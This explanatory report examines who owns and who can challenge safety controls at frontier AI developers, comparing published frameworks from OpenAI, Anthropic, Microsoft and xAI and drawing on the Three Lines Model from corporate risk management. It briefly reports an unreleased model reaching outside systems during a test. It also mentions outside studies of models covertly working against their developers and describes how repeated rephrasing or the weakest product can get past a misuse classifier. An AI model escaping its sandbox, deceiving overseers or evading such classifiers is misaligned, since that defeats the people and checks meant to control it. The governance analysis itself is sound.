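# Who owns safety controls at frontier AI developers, and who can challenge them

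## What do risk ownership and independent challenge mean?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can help with useful work, but also with some kinds of serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. A safety control is any technical or procedural measure that developers use to prevent, detect or limit harm from a model. Examples include a misuse classifier, which is a separate model that scores each request so that the system can block dangerous ones; a sandbox, which is a sealed computing environment for tests; and a review that a model has to pass before release. The word "control" comes from corporate risk management. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the main professional body for people who check how organisations manage risk, uses it for any action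 that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its goals.

The control owner is the person or team that builds and runs a safety control. The risk owner is the person who answers for keeping a given risk at an acceptable level. People easily confuse the two roles, and the same person often holds both, but the risk owner's job is broader. If a misuse classifier works exactly as its engineers designed it, but users still get dangerous help by splitting a question into innocent-looking pieces, the control owner has done their job. The risk owner must still find another control, restrict who can use the model, or withdraw it.

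No control is perfect, so someone also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with authority, to proceed despite a known remaining risk. This decision naturally belongs at a release gate, a point where a model may not advance to wider use until a named person or body approves. A company can put a gate before public launch and another before internal deployment, the use of the model by its own staff and systems, which sometimes starts long before any customer sees the model. Developers set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides, in a published policy called a safety framework.

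Independent challenge is critical review by people who have the knowledge, information and standing to change a decision, and who do not gain from its outcome. An expert reviewer who never sees the test results cannot challenge much, and neither can a well-informed one whom the decision-maker does not have to answer. When such a review goes well, it gives the board or the public assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement that the controls work as described.

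### To advise, to veto, to escalate

When a company says its safety team "reviews" every launch, the public learns little, because reviewers can have very different powers. An adviser gives an opinion, which the decision-maker may ignore. Someone with a veto can stop the launch by withholding consent. Someone with a power to escalate can take a disagreement with the decision-maker to a more senior manager or the board for a decision.

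The difference between these powers becomes visible only when people disagree. Suppose a reviewer objects to a launch two days beforehand. If the reviewer can only advise, the launch can go ahead anyway. If the reviewer has a veto, the launch can't go ahead until the reviewer consents or someone takes the veto away. If the reviewer can escalate the objection to the board, the result depends on whether the launch waits while the board considers it, which a policy can easily leave unspecified. If the launch doesn't wait, the board is reviewing a decision that someone else has already made.

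Internal auditors can escalate a risk, but resolving it is someone else's job. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Standard 2600*, in its 2017 version, a head of audit who concludes that management may have accepted too much risk must raise it with senior management and, if that does not settle it, tell the board. (The institute has since rewritten its standards, but Epsom and Ewell Borough Council, an English local authority, lists a rule with the same title, number 11.5, in the newer set.) Banking rules can give managers a matching duty. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Senior Management* (2014) provisions require systems to track problems and pass them upward so that someone resolves them.

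A veto is usually stronger than escalation, but someone who can block a launch shares in the decision to allow it, and so is poorly placed to judge later whether that decision was sound. A veto that the chief executive can quietly override is in effect only advice.

### The Three Lines Model

Companies that want to divide up these jobs commonly borrow terms from the Three Lines Model, which developed in finance. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a short history from a seller of risk-management software, traces the model to a 2003 paper in which Britain's financial regulator noted that many firms already had "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published its own version in 2013 and revised it heavily in 2020.

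The IIA's 2020 model places a governing body at the top, which in a company is normally the board of directors. The board answers to shareholders and others with a stake in the company. It decides how much risk the company is willing to take, its "risk appetite", and gives management the responsibility and resources to do the work. Management includes the first two lines. People in the first line make and deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. People in the second line, such as risk, compliance or security staff, provide specialist knowledge, monitor the first line and challenge it. Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of the other two and tell the board whether the arrangements are sound. External auditors and other outside reviewers can provide further checks if the board requests them or a regulator requires them.

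Management reports to the board, typically through the chief executive. A chief risk officer may also report directly to the board, as the law requires at some regulated financial firms. The head of internal audit answers to the board rather than to management. The board hires and fires that person, approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets with them without managers present.

Under the 2020 text, the first line remains responsible for managing a risk, however many specialists support it, so a risk team that catches a mistake does not become the owner of the risk. Second-line staff are also, in the IIA's words, "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because their support and challenge feed into management's own decisions. A direct line to the board puts an AI company's safety team in a better position to object, but the team is still part of management.

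The 2013 version of the model separated the lines more strictly. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, quotes its wording, which made management control the first line of defense, risk and compliance oversight the second, and independent assurance the third. IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, a companion guide from December 2020, recounts the criticism of that version and the changes that followed. Critics told the institute that "lines" suggested silos and a sequence in which problems pass from one group to the next, that the board seemed detached from the organisation below it, and that small organisations could not use the model. The institute dropped the word "defense", partly because companies also take risks on purpose. It kept the numbering because it was familiar, but redefined the lines as roles that all operate at the same time and that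 an organisation may blend or separate. One person can now hold both first-line and second-line roles.

That flexibility helps a company of thirty people, but it also means a large company can claim to follow the model while the same manager runs a product and checks its risks.

The IIA published a replacement for the 2020 text on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds that it keeps the core structure and adds material on accountability and coordination. Marks thinks the new definition of the second line is so broad that it would include finance staff and production supervisors, and he asks what board decision the model would change. His complaint about the definition also applies to the 2020 paper, which used nearly the same one, though he doesn't acknowledge this. His criticism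 is fair, because a reader can know everyone's role at a company without knowing who can stop a launch.

### Schuett's three lines for an AI company

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described how the lines would apply at an AI developer in an article that preceded his *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). His first line is research and product development. Responsibility for risk starts with the lead of each research project at a research laboratory, or the manager of each AI product at a large technology company. It then passes up through middle managers to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting it between two executives, since each can then rely on the other to handle it.

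Schuett assigns the second line to a risk management team, together with legal and compliance staff. The chief risk officer is solely accountable for the risk management process. Lawyers count as second line only while they advise; if they are responsible for compliance itself, they belong to the first line. He would rather not give second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because in practice they rarely regard risk management as their job. That advice is hard to follow at a laboratory where only the safety researchers understand the tests. The third line is internal audit, perhaps with help from an ethics board independent of management. When Schuett wrote, most laboratories had neither a risk team nor an audit team, though OpenAI had just set up a group to manage risk.

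The most concrete benefit Schuett claims for developers is finding gaps in risk coverage. Two teams can each assume that the other is handling a risk, and a company that has to write down who owns each risk will notice. He also expects auditors to find measures that look good on paper but fail in practice, and he calls this one of the best arguments for the model. The model would also help the board, whose outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. They need an ally inside the company who does not work for those executives. Schuett mentions other supposed benefits, such as easier hiring and cheaper finance, but mostly dismisses them.

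He acknowledges that he found no high-quality study of whether the Three Lines Model reduces risk in any industry, and that his own case for it rests on plausibility. Public records list many AI incidents, but no public data show how many came from gaps in responsibility. He answers the objection that good people matter more than good structure by saying that a company needs both. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can infer from an organisation chart.

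### Five tests of independence

The answers to five questions largely establish whether a reviewer is independent, regardless of job title. The IIA's 2020 model specifies the answers to four of them for the head of internal audit.

| Test | What to ask about a reviewer | The 2020 model's answer for the head of audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who is the reviewer's boss, and does that boss gain from the launch? | The board is the primary boss; a senior manager may handle administration |
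| Pay | Do bonus, shares or promotion depend on launches or sales? | None given |
| Budget | Who decides how many staff and how much computing time the reviewer gets? | The board approves and resources the audit plan |
| Access | Can the reviewer see raw results, logs and the model itself without the reviewed team's permission? | Unfettered access to people, resources and data |
| Dismissal | Who can fire the reviewer, or move the reviewer to other work? | The board hires and fires |

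Pay belongs on the list, although the 2020 model omits it. Arndorfer and Minto, whose 2015 critique of the model Schuett summarises, argued that companies have tended to reward first-line staff for profit over caution, and that second-line staff often work closely enough with them to pick up their attitudes. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has the same problem, even if they work separately from first-line staff. If a developer pays all its staff partly in shares, hardly any insider is fully independent in this respect, so it is more useful to ask how much a reviewer stands to lose by saying no.

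Schuett, citing research on banks, warns that second-line staff may not realise their access is limited to what the first line chooses to show them. Failing one test can also undermine the others, since a reviewer who reports to the board and can read everything is still in a weak position if the head of product can reassign her next week. And a reviewer can pass all five tests but be useless if she lacks the expertise to understand what the engineers have built.

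### One classifier, five jobs

A classifier can be used to block requests for help with biological weapons. It gives each request a score, and the system refuses any request that scores above a cut-off. The classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, such as a virology student's question. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but blocks more harmless requests. So the miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that get through, depends partly on the software and partly on the cut-off the company chooses.

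The choice of cut-off matters more than it may seem. If each attempt gets through with probability *m*, and attempts are independent, a person who tries *n* different wordings succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With fifty tries, that probability is about 40% at a miss rate of 1% and about 78% at a miss rate of 3%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from refusals, and the company may ban the account long before the fiftieth try. Still, an engineer who slightly changes the cut-off to reduce customer complaints may be making a decision that belongs with someone several levels more senior.

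The first-line engineering team that built the classifier is its control owner. The risk owner is the executive accountable for what the model does in the world.

It is harder to say who should set the acceptable miss rate. The board sets the risk appetite in broad terms, which someone must turn into a number. The second-line risk team could sensibly propose a rate, say 1%, for the risk owner or a release committee to approve. Marks likewise says that risk staff may recommend standards and that management, often with the board, approves them. If the risk team sets the number by itself, it is acting as management. The IIA's guide describes people who determine limits and set policy as "in the kitchen making sausages", and they cannot then give a fully independent opinion on whether the limit was a good one.

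Builders should test their own classifier, but the test result used at the release gate should come from people who did not build it, using prompts the builders have never seen. These testers can be second-line staff or an outside organisation.

Suppose they measure 3%. The company can improve the classifier, delay the launch, restrict access to the model, or accept the higher rate. The risk owner, not the engineers, decides whether to accept it if the board has delegated that much authority. Otherwise, the board decides. A useful record would give the measured rate, the reason for going ahead, the other controls that compensate for the higher rate, and the date the acceptance expires.

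Internal audit checks that all this happened. Its staff need to find out whether the test came before the decision, whether the classifier now in service is the version the testers saw, whether anyone has moved the cut-off since, and whether the person who signed had the authority to sign. They can do this without knowing more virology than the testers. They report what they find to the board. They must have had no part in choosing the 1%, or they would be auditing their own decision.

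Suppose one product manager holds all five jobs, the launch is on Thursday, and the 3% result arrives on Tuesday. The manager can still launch on time without lying. One way is to decide that 1% was overcautious and raise the limit in the standard to 3%. Another is to rerun the test with prompts closer to the ones the classifier was trained on, and get 0.8%. In both cases, the launch document can truthfully state that the classifier met the company's standard. The manager can also leave the limit alone, launch, and resolve to fix the problem next month, which accepts the risk without recording it.

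The board never learns that there was a choice. The test misses the same problems as the design, because the same person thought of both. If someone later gets dangerous help from the model, investigators will struggle to tell whether the company chose to accept that risk or never made a decision about it. All of this can happen even when the manager is conscientious and believes the classifier is good enough.

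Separating these roles can also cause problems. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for wholesale financial markets, warns that companies that add half-lines between the main lines can dilute or fragment responsibility. Before the roles are separated, the product manager at least knows who is responsible. A small developer could reasonably leave the building and much of the testing in one team. The product manager should first lose the power to accept a higher miss rate, including by rewriting the limit, because whoever holds that power can undo everyone else's work. Control of the deciding test should move next, because if the test is easy enough, the question of whether to accept a higher miss rate never reaches the person with authority to answer it.

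## Who owns the safety controls inside AI developers?

Frontier developers publish a good deal about the risks that worry them and the safeguards they use, but much less about who runs each safeguard. Readers of their safety frameworks can often find out who approves a launch, but not who has to fix the misuse classifier when it fails.

The controls that matter most here are training safeguards, misuse classifiers, security, test environments such as sandboxes, and monitoring of internal deployment. Training safeguards change the model itself, for instance by teaching it to refuse requests for weapons. Security stops outsiders and staff from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

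The table draws on the current frameworks of four developers: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). "Not disclosed" means the company names no owner for the control in its framework.

| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | xAI |
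|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework as a whole | Two legal entities, one for California law and one for EU rules | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Executive Officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide on deployment | "Risk owners", without names or areas |
| Training safeguards | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Misuse classifiers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
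| Security | Not disclosed, though the Chief Information Security Officer may propose changes to the framework | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Test environments | Not disclosed; OpenAI lists sandboxing among its security measures | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Monitoring of internal deployment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; the company plans central logs of all critical development work | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

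None of the four names an owner for any of the five controls. The controls may still have owners, since a company may list them in an internal register or name them in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. A company may also have reasons to keep engineers' names private, because a person who can switch off a classifier is an obvious target for attackers. But it can publish a job title without exposing anyone, and these companies already publish titles for other purposes.

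OpenAI assigns responsibility in the most unusual way. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU's code of practice. This helps a regulator identify which company to fine, but it is less useful to an engineer who has found a flaw in a sandbox and wants to know whom to tell.

At Amazon, the team that builds a model is responsible, at least at first, for responding when the model crosses one of the company's danger thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes Amazon's framework as saying that "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". In the passages on thresholds that METR quotes from Google DeepMind and Meta, both companies write only "we".

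Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a score sheet from a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, rates five developers on whether they have "clearly defined risk owners for every key risk". In July 2025, xAI got 75%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI and Meta 10% each, and Google DeepMind zero. On a related criterion, whether the company has settled how it makes go/no-go decisions, xAI scored lowest at 10%, while Anthropic and Meta got 75% each and OpenAI and Google DeepMind 50% each. The scores reflect graders' judgement and predate every framework in the table. Still, the difference between the two sets of scores makes sense, because a company can assign someone a risk without settling how that person should make decisions, and it can have a careful decision procedure without making anyone in particular responsible for the risk.

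### How developers divide the work

Anthropic comes closest to making one person answerable for all its safety controls. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy and getting the work enough resources. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. Below the officer, "internal subject matter experts", whom Anthropic doesn't name, assess the risks and draft the Risk Reports published every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive then decide together whether the assessment is adequate.

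An officer with such a broad job is useful because one risk usually needs several controls. Anthropic's listed controls against people seeking help with a biological weapon are classifiers, exemptions that let trusted users past the classifiers, red-teaming (having people attack the system to find its weaknesses), bug bounties and threat intelligence. If a trusted user with an exemption gets dangerous help, the classifier team did nothing wrong, because the system let the user past on purpose. The team that grants exemptions may also have followed its checklist. Someone has to be responsible for problems that fall between the two teams, and at Anthropic it is at least clear that this is the officer.

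The arrangement also concentrates responsibility in one officer, who implements the policy, interprets it, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Staff can instead report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command.

OpenAI also has senior staff for safety across its products, but divides the work among more of them. It has a Head of Safety Systems and a separate Head of Preparedness, whose unit deals with catastrophic risks. Both can propose changes to the governance framework, and so can the heads of security, compliance and legal. Being allowed to propose a policy change is very different from owning a control, and OpenAI doesn't explain in that document how responsibilities are divided among these heads.

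Sandboxes show why it matters which team owns a control. OpenAI lists sandboxing, with outward network access restricted by default, as a security measure against insider threats. But researchers are the ones who need the sandbox, and those testing whether a model can hack want realistic tools and targets, while security engineers want as few openings as possible. If each group believes the other sets the rules, the sandbox keeps its previous settings. OpenAI has since had to tighten sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

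The list of controls that need owners also keeps growing. OpenAI's *Research and releases*, an index of its safety posts, includes work on monitors that read a model's internal activity and interrupt forbidden behaviour in real time, on isolating the environments where models train, and on applying safety requirements across the services that offer OpenAI's models. Each of these extends beyond any single product.

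Microsoft applies some safety controls to the model and others to the products that people build on it. Its most advanced models first go through benchmark tests of general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering. A model that does well enough gets a closer examination for dangerous capabilities, and Microsoft rates each capability low, medium, high or critical. If a capability is rated high or critical, Microsoft has to apply safeguards and test again until the rating falls to medium or below. The Executive Officers, or their delegates, then decide whether to deploy the model.

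After that, Microsoft shares responsibility with the internal teams and outside customers who build on the model. It tells them what the model can do and which evaluations to run on their systems. It expects some remaining risks, such as bias, to need further work from whoever puts the model into a product, because many harms depend on how the model is used. A medical assistant and a coding assistant can go wrong in different ways even if they run on the same model.

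A team that builds on a model can also change it by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new material. Microsoft runs its first-stage screening whenever it fine-tunes a model with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If an outside developer hasn't disclosed the original figure, Microsoft sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The threshold makes clear when a modification needs central attention, but it is crude, because a small amount of well-chosen training can undo a safeguard that took far more effort to build. Microsoft partly addresses this by requiring a new examination if later changes materially alter the risk from a model it has already examined closely.

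### xAI's risk owners

Among the developers in the table, only xAI organises responsibility by risk. In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (February 2025), xAI said it intended to designate risk owners responsible for "proactively mitigating" the risks of its model, Grok. There would be a risk owner for each area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, and loss of control over the model.

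The later versions are vaguer. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) still mentions risk owners but no longer lists their areas. The June 2026 framework moves nearly the same sentence to the section on incident reporting and adds that the owners monitor for critical incidents. By then xAI was tracking four main areas of risk, including the newly added manipulation, but it didn't say whether each had an owner.

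Other changes affect what an owner would have to do. In the February draft, xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat, and would shut down a system if running it made catastrophe materially more likely. In the August version, xAI wrote that it "may" take these steps. That version did set numerical limits for deployment. A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. In June 2026, xAI described criteria with a safety margin but gave no figures. An owner of loss of control at xAI may well have a target to meet, but the public does not know what it is or whether xAI has such an owner.

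Assigning owners by risk is still a good idea, as xAI's history shows. In August 2025, outside tests put its models below a human professional at hacking, so xAI relied on training and instructing them to refuse clearly criminal requests. Ten months later, xAI wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance and with developing exploits, and it listed filters and monitoring among its defences. An owner of cyber risk would have had reason to watch for this change. A team that owned refusal training would have had no particular reason to look, since its control could work as well as before while the danger grew.

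Naming an owner for each risk doesn't settle who maintains the controls that several risks share. The same filter may have to serve the person responsible for biological weapons risks and the person responsible for hacking risks, who may want different settings or compete for the same engineers. Four risks and five kinds of control make twenty combinations. A company needs owners for both risks and controls, plus someone who can settle disputes between them.

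### The dispersal of OpenAI's Preparedness work

OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. For a while, it was publicly known who led the team. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, another staff member, managed the daily work.

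In April 2025 Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had left management three weeks earlier to become an "intern" on a healthcare team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, OpenAI had brought "all governance" under its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, with leaders rotating on one-year terms. Several teams now handled the Preparedness work, covering areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations.

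This division is reasonable on paper. OpenAI said in the same month that the committee would review one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assess the remaining risk and advise the leadership. The separation can even help, because the people who measure the danger are less likely to be the people who have promised to remove it. But as far as anyone outside could see, the company no longer had a person whose whole job was the outcome. A committee chair with a one-year term is a poor substitute, because more than a year can easily pass between when a safeguard is planned and when it fails.

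A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people inside the company, and said "I could never really tell what we had promised". The employee also couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promises or who was working on them. The employee had left before the article came out, and was probably describing the period before the dispersal, when the Preparedness team still had a head. If so, having a central team with a named leader hadn't made ownership clear to colleagues either.

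In December 2025, OpenAI was again advertising for a Head of Preparedness (Fortune, 2025). Fortune named Mądry as the previous head, omitting Candela. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, linked the appointment to the "extremely powerful models" that OpenAI was working on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

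OpenAI was looking for a single head again about eight months after news of the dispersal came out, which suggests the company missed having one. The dispersed arrangement may not have failed, though, since stronger models would be a reason to hire a senior person under any structure. The appointment also doesn't show whether the evaluation and safeguard teams now report to Scandinaro or whether he coordinates teams that report to someone else. He could order a fix only if they report to him.

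### Should product teams own the controls?

The best argument for leaving controls with the people who build the product is that they know how it works. They know which requests are normal, where a user can paste in a document, and which setting an impatient customer will change first. A central team has to learn this from them, usually late. On a related point, OpenAI expects monitoring of the deployed system to work better than testing the model beforehand for manipulation, such as using a model to run a political influence campaign.

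The engineers who build a product can also fix the problems they find in it. A central safety team that discovers a coding assistant leaking passwords has to file a request and wait for the product's engineers to schedule the fix, but if those engineers own the control, they can start the same day. And they can't treat safety as someone else's job, which is a danger when a company has a large safety department.

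Another argument for product teams, drawn from recent history at OpenAI, is that central safety groups are easy to deprive of resources or dissolve. The company promised computing power to its Superalignment team, which was working on how to make AI systems safe if they are smarter than people. The team never got it, according to press reporting that Obsolete recounts. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and its co-leader Jan Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October the company also disbanded the team of Miles Brundage, its adviser on readiness for very advanced AI, and moved the work to other departments. A product team rarely disappears while its product makes money, so safeguards that are part of its ordinary work may last longer than those that depend on a separate unit and budget.

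An obvious objection to letting product teams own safety controls is that they then assess their own work while facing launch deadlines and other duties. Anthropic acknowledges the underlying conflict when it explains its public safety goals, saying that the work can require "sacrifices" from several parts of the company and can run against "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". If that is true at a company founded partly out of concern for safety, a product manager with a revenue target will feel the conflict too.

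xAI's honesty threshold shows how the problem can look from outside. The February 2025 draft gave "<50%" as an example of the rate of lying that the company might allow on the test. Six months later the same figure was the real criterion. Perhaps xAI's staff studied the matter and concluded that half was right. But when nobody outside the group that has to pass a test has a say in the pass mark, the placeholder is a convenient choice. Microsoft has tried to prevent something similar at one point in its process: experts independent of the model's development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, so the builders can't avoid an awkward examination by not asking for one.

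Controls that many products share cause a different problem, and probably a more serious one for AI developers, because so many products run on a single model. Suppose a company has five products. Four of them each let through 1% of dangerous requests. The fifth, which handles a twentieth of the traffic, lets through 5% because its team loosened its copy of the classifier after customers complained. If dangerous requests are distributed like the rest of the traffic, the company's overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5%, or 1.2%, which looks acceptable. But a determined attacker will try all five products and use the weakest, so the rate that matters is 5%. Each team can make a reasonable decision for its own customers and still expose the company to a risk that no one decided to accept.

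Companies can have the same trouble deciding whether a control applies at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Obsolete points out that OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, weeks before publishing a report that called it a frontier model. If the team responsible for meeting the launch date also decides which releases need a report before launch, it will tend to narrow the definition of "frontier".

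The evidence from inside the companies is thin, and much of it comes from people who left OpenAI, some of them unhappily. It fits an arrangement in which product teams own some controls and people outside those teams own others, better than one in which either group owns them all. Product teams are the natural owners of controls specific to their product, such as limits on what a coding assistant may delete. A classifier, sandbox or monitoring system that several teams use needs one named owner outside those teams, and no product team should be able to change its settings alone.

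A central owner who is blamed for every dangerous answer, but never hears from the virology student whose homework the system refused, will set the classifier too strictly, so product teams need a way to contest the owner's decisions. The central owner also needs engineers and computing power that don't depend on the product teams' goodwill. Otherwise it will end up like the Superalignment team, with a large responsibility and few resources to carry it out.

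## Who can challenge the owners, and who can stop a release?

A conscientious risk owner can still be wrong, so it matters who else examines a decision and what they can do about it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive and the board can stop a release. The specialists who study the evidence either advise the chief executive or decide with him. Someone outside management has to agree beforehand only in special cases.

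### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps of a release decision, and in May 2026 OpenAI still referred readers to it for the details. Staff first test a new model for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is capable enough to need special safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

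Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, so a product team can't settle that question alone.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI states plainly that the leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who decides when members disagree. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible engineering advice but an odd instruction for a group that is supposed to challenge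 decisions.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If an executive overrules the group, there is therefore a record that the group disagreed. A member's objection may go unrecorded if the chair overrules it, because OpenAI doesn't mention documenting minority views.

In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was in effect running all the governance work, including decisions about which safeguards were necessary. If she decides which safeguards a model needs and then leads the group that judges whether they are sufficient, she is partly reviewing her own work. OpenAI did not name the group's other members.

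The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand information from executives, and the full board can reverse a decision. The committee is more independent than at first. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Altman and several of the staff whose work it would oversee. By September, Altman had left it and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair.

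The framework doesn't require OpenAI to wait for the committee before launching a model, so the board may well be reversing a release that has already happened. Reversal is still useful for a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can switch it off, but it can't undo what users did with the model in the meantime.

A challenger also needs a standard to appeal to, and OpenAI's has become more flexible. MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, reported at the time that the first version of the framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That may be a better test, since a capable model with strong safeguards can be safer than a weaker one with none, but it is much harder to prove that an executive applied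 it wrongly.

The leadership can also change the framework. Proposed changes go through the same process as releases, in which the group recommends and the leadership decides. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", its highest danger level. The existing text required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI suspected that its Astra model had reached Critical for hacking, and it was still rewriting the framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

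### "May be reviewed"

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, describes how the company handles a model in research, internal deployment and external release. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. This adds safety reviews well before launch, while the 2025 framework concentrated mostly on deployment. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, whereas the 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing the reports on every covered deployment.

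One innocent explanation is that a company with gates at three stages makes far more decisions than one that only reviews launches, too many for a committee of senior staff to examine. But the wording would also fit a process that releases a frontier model without the group seeing it. OpenAI published the post as a general explanation, not an amendment to the framework, so the framework's stricter wording presumably still applies to launches. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating which determinations the group must see.

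Who can challenge the owners matters more because OpenAI has moved its safety staff closer to the people they check. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report from July 2026, describes a reorganisation that put the safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launch decisions. He may be right, since a reviewer who first sees a model two weeks before launch can't change much. But Glaese, who runs the safety department, is now also responsible for delivering research.

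It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Combining the jobs hasn't stopped Glaese from halting work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that when OpenAI tightened its requirements in August, she said staff couldn't proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new ones, however long that took. An executive with authority over research can stop it faster than any committee. The arrangement's weakness would show only if she misjudged a risk, because the people best placed to correct her are her subordinates.

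OpenAI has also begun to let in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help to debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is more of a consultant than a challenger.

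Depending on the evaluation, assessors can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is far more than outsiders usually get. But Altman had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. The assessors' main power is to publish their findings, which can embarrass a company into changing a decision, but only if they come out in time.

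### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic gives its internal reviewer more formal power than OpenAI does. Its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve decisions to develop or deploy a model, so the officer can formally veto them. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he has a personal stake in the company and a leading role in the research he reviews.

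Anthropic has two bodies outside management, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a small group of trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic designed the Trust so that it elects a majority of the board and its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's board and the Trust don't normally have to approve a Risk Report. However, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an explainer from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), both must approve it if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model's marginal risk is low, meaning that the model adds little to the danger rival models have already created. OpenAI also allows itself to relax safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but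 the decision goes through its usual process.

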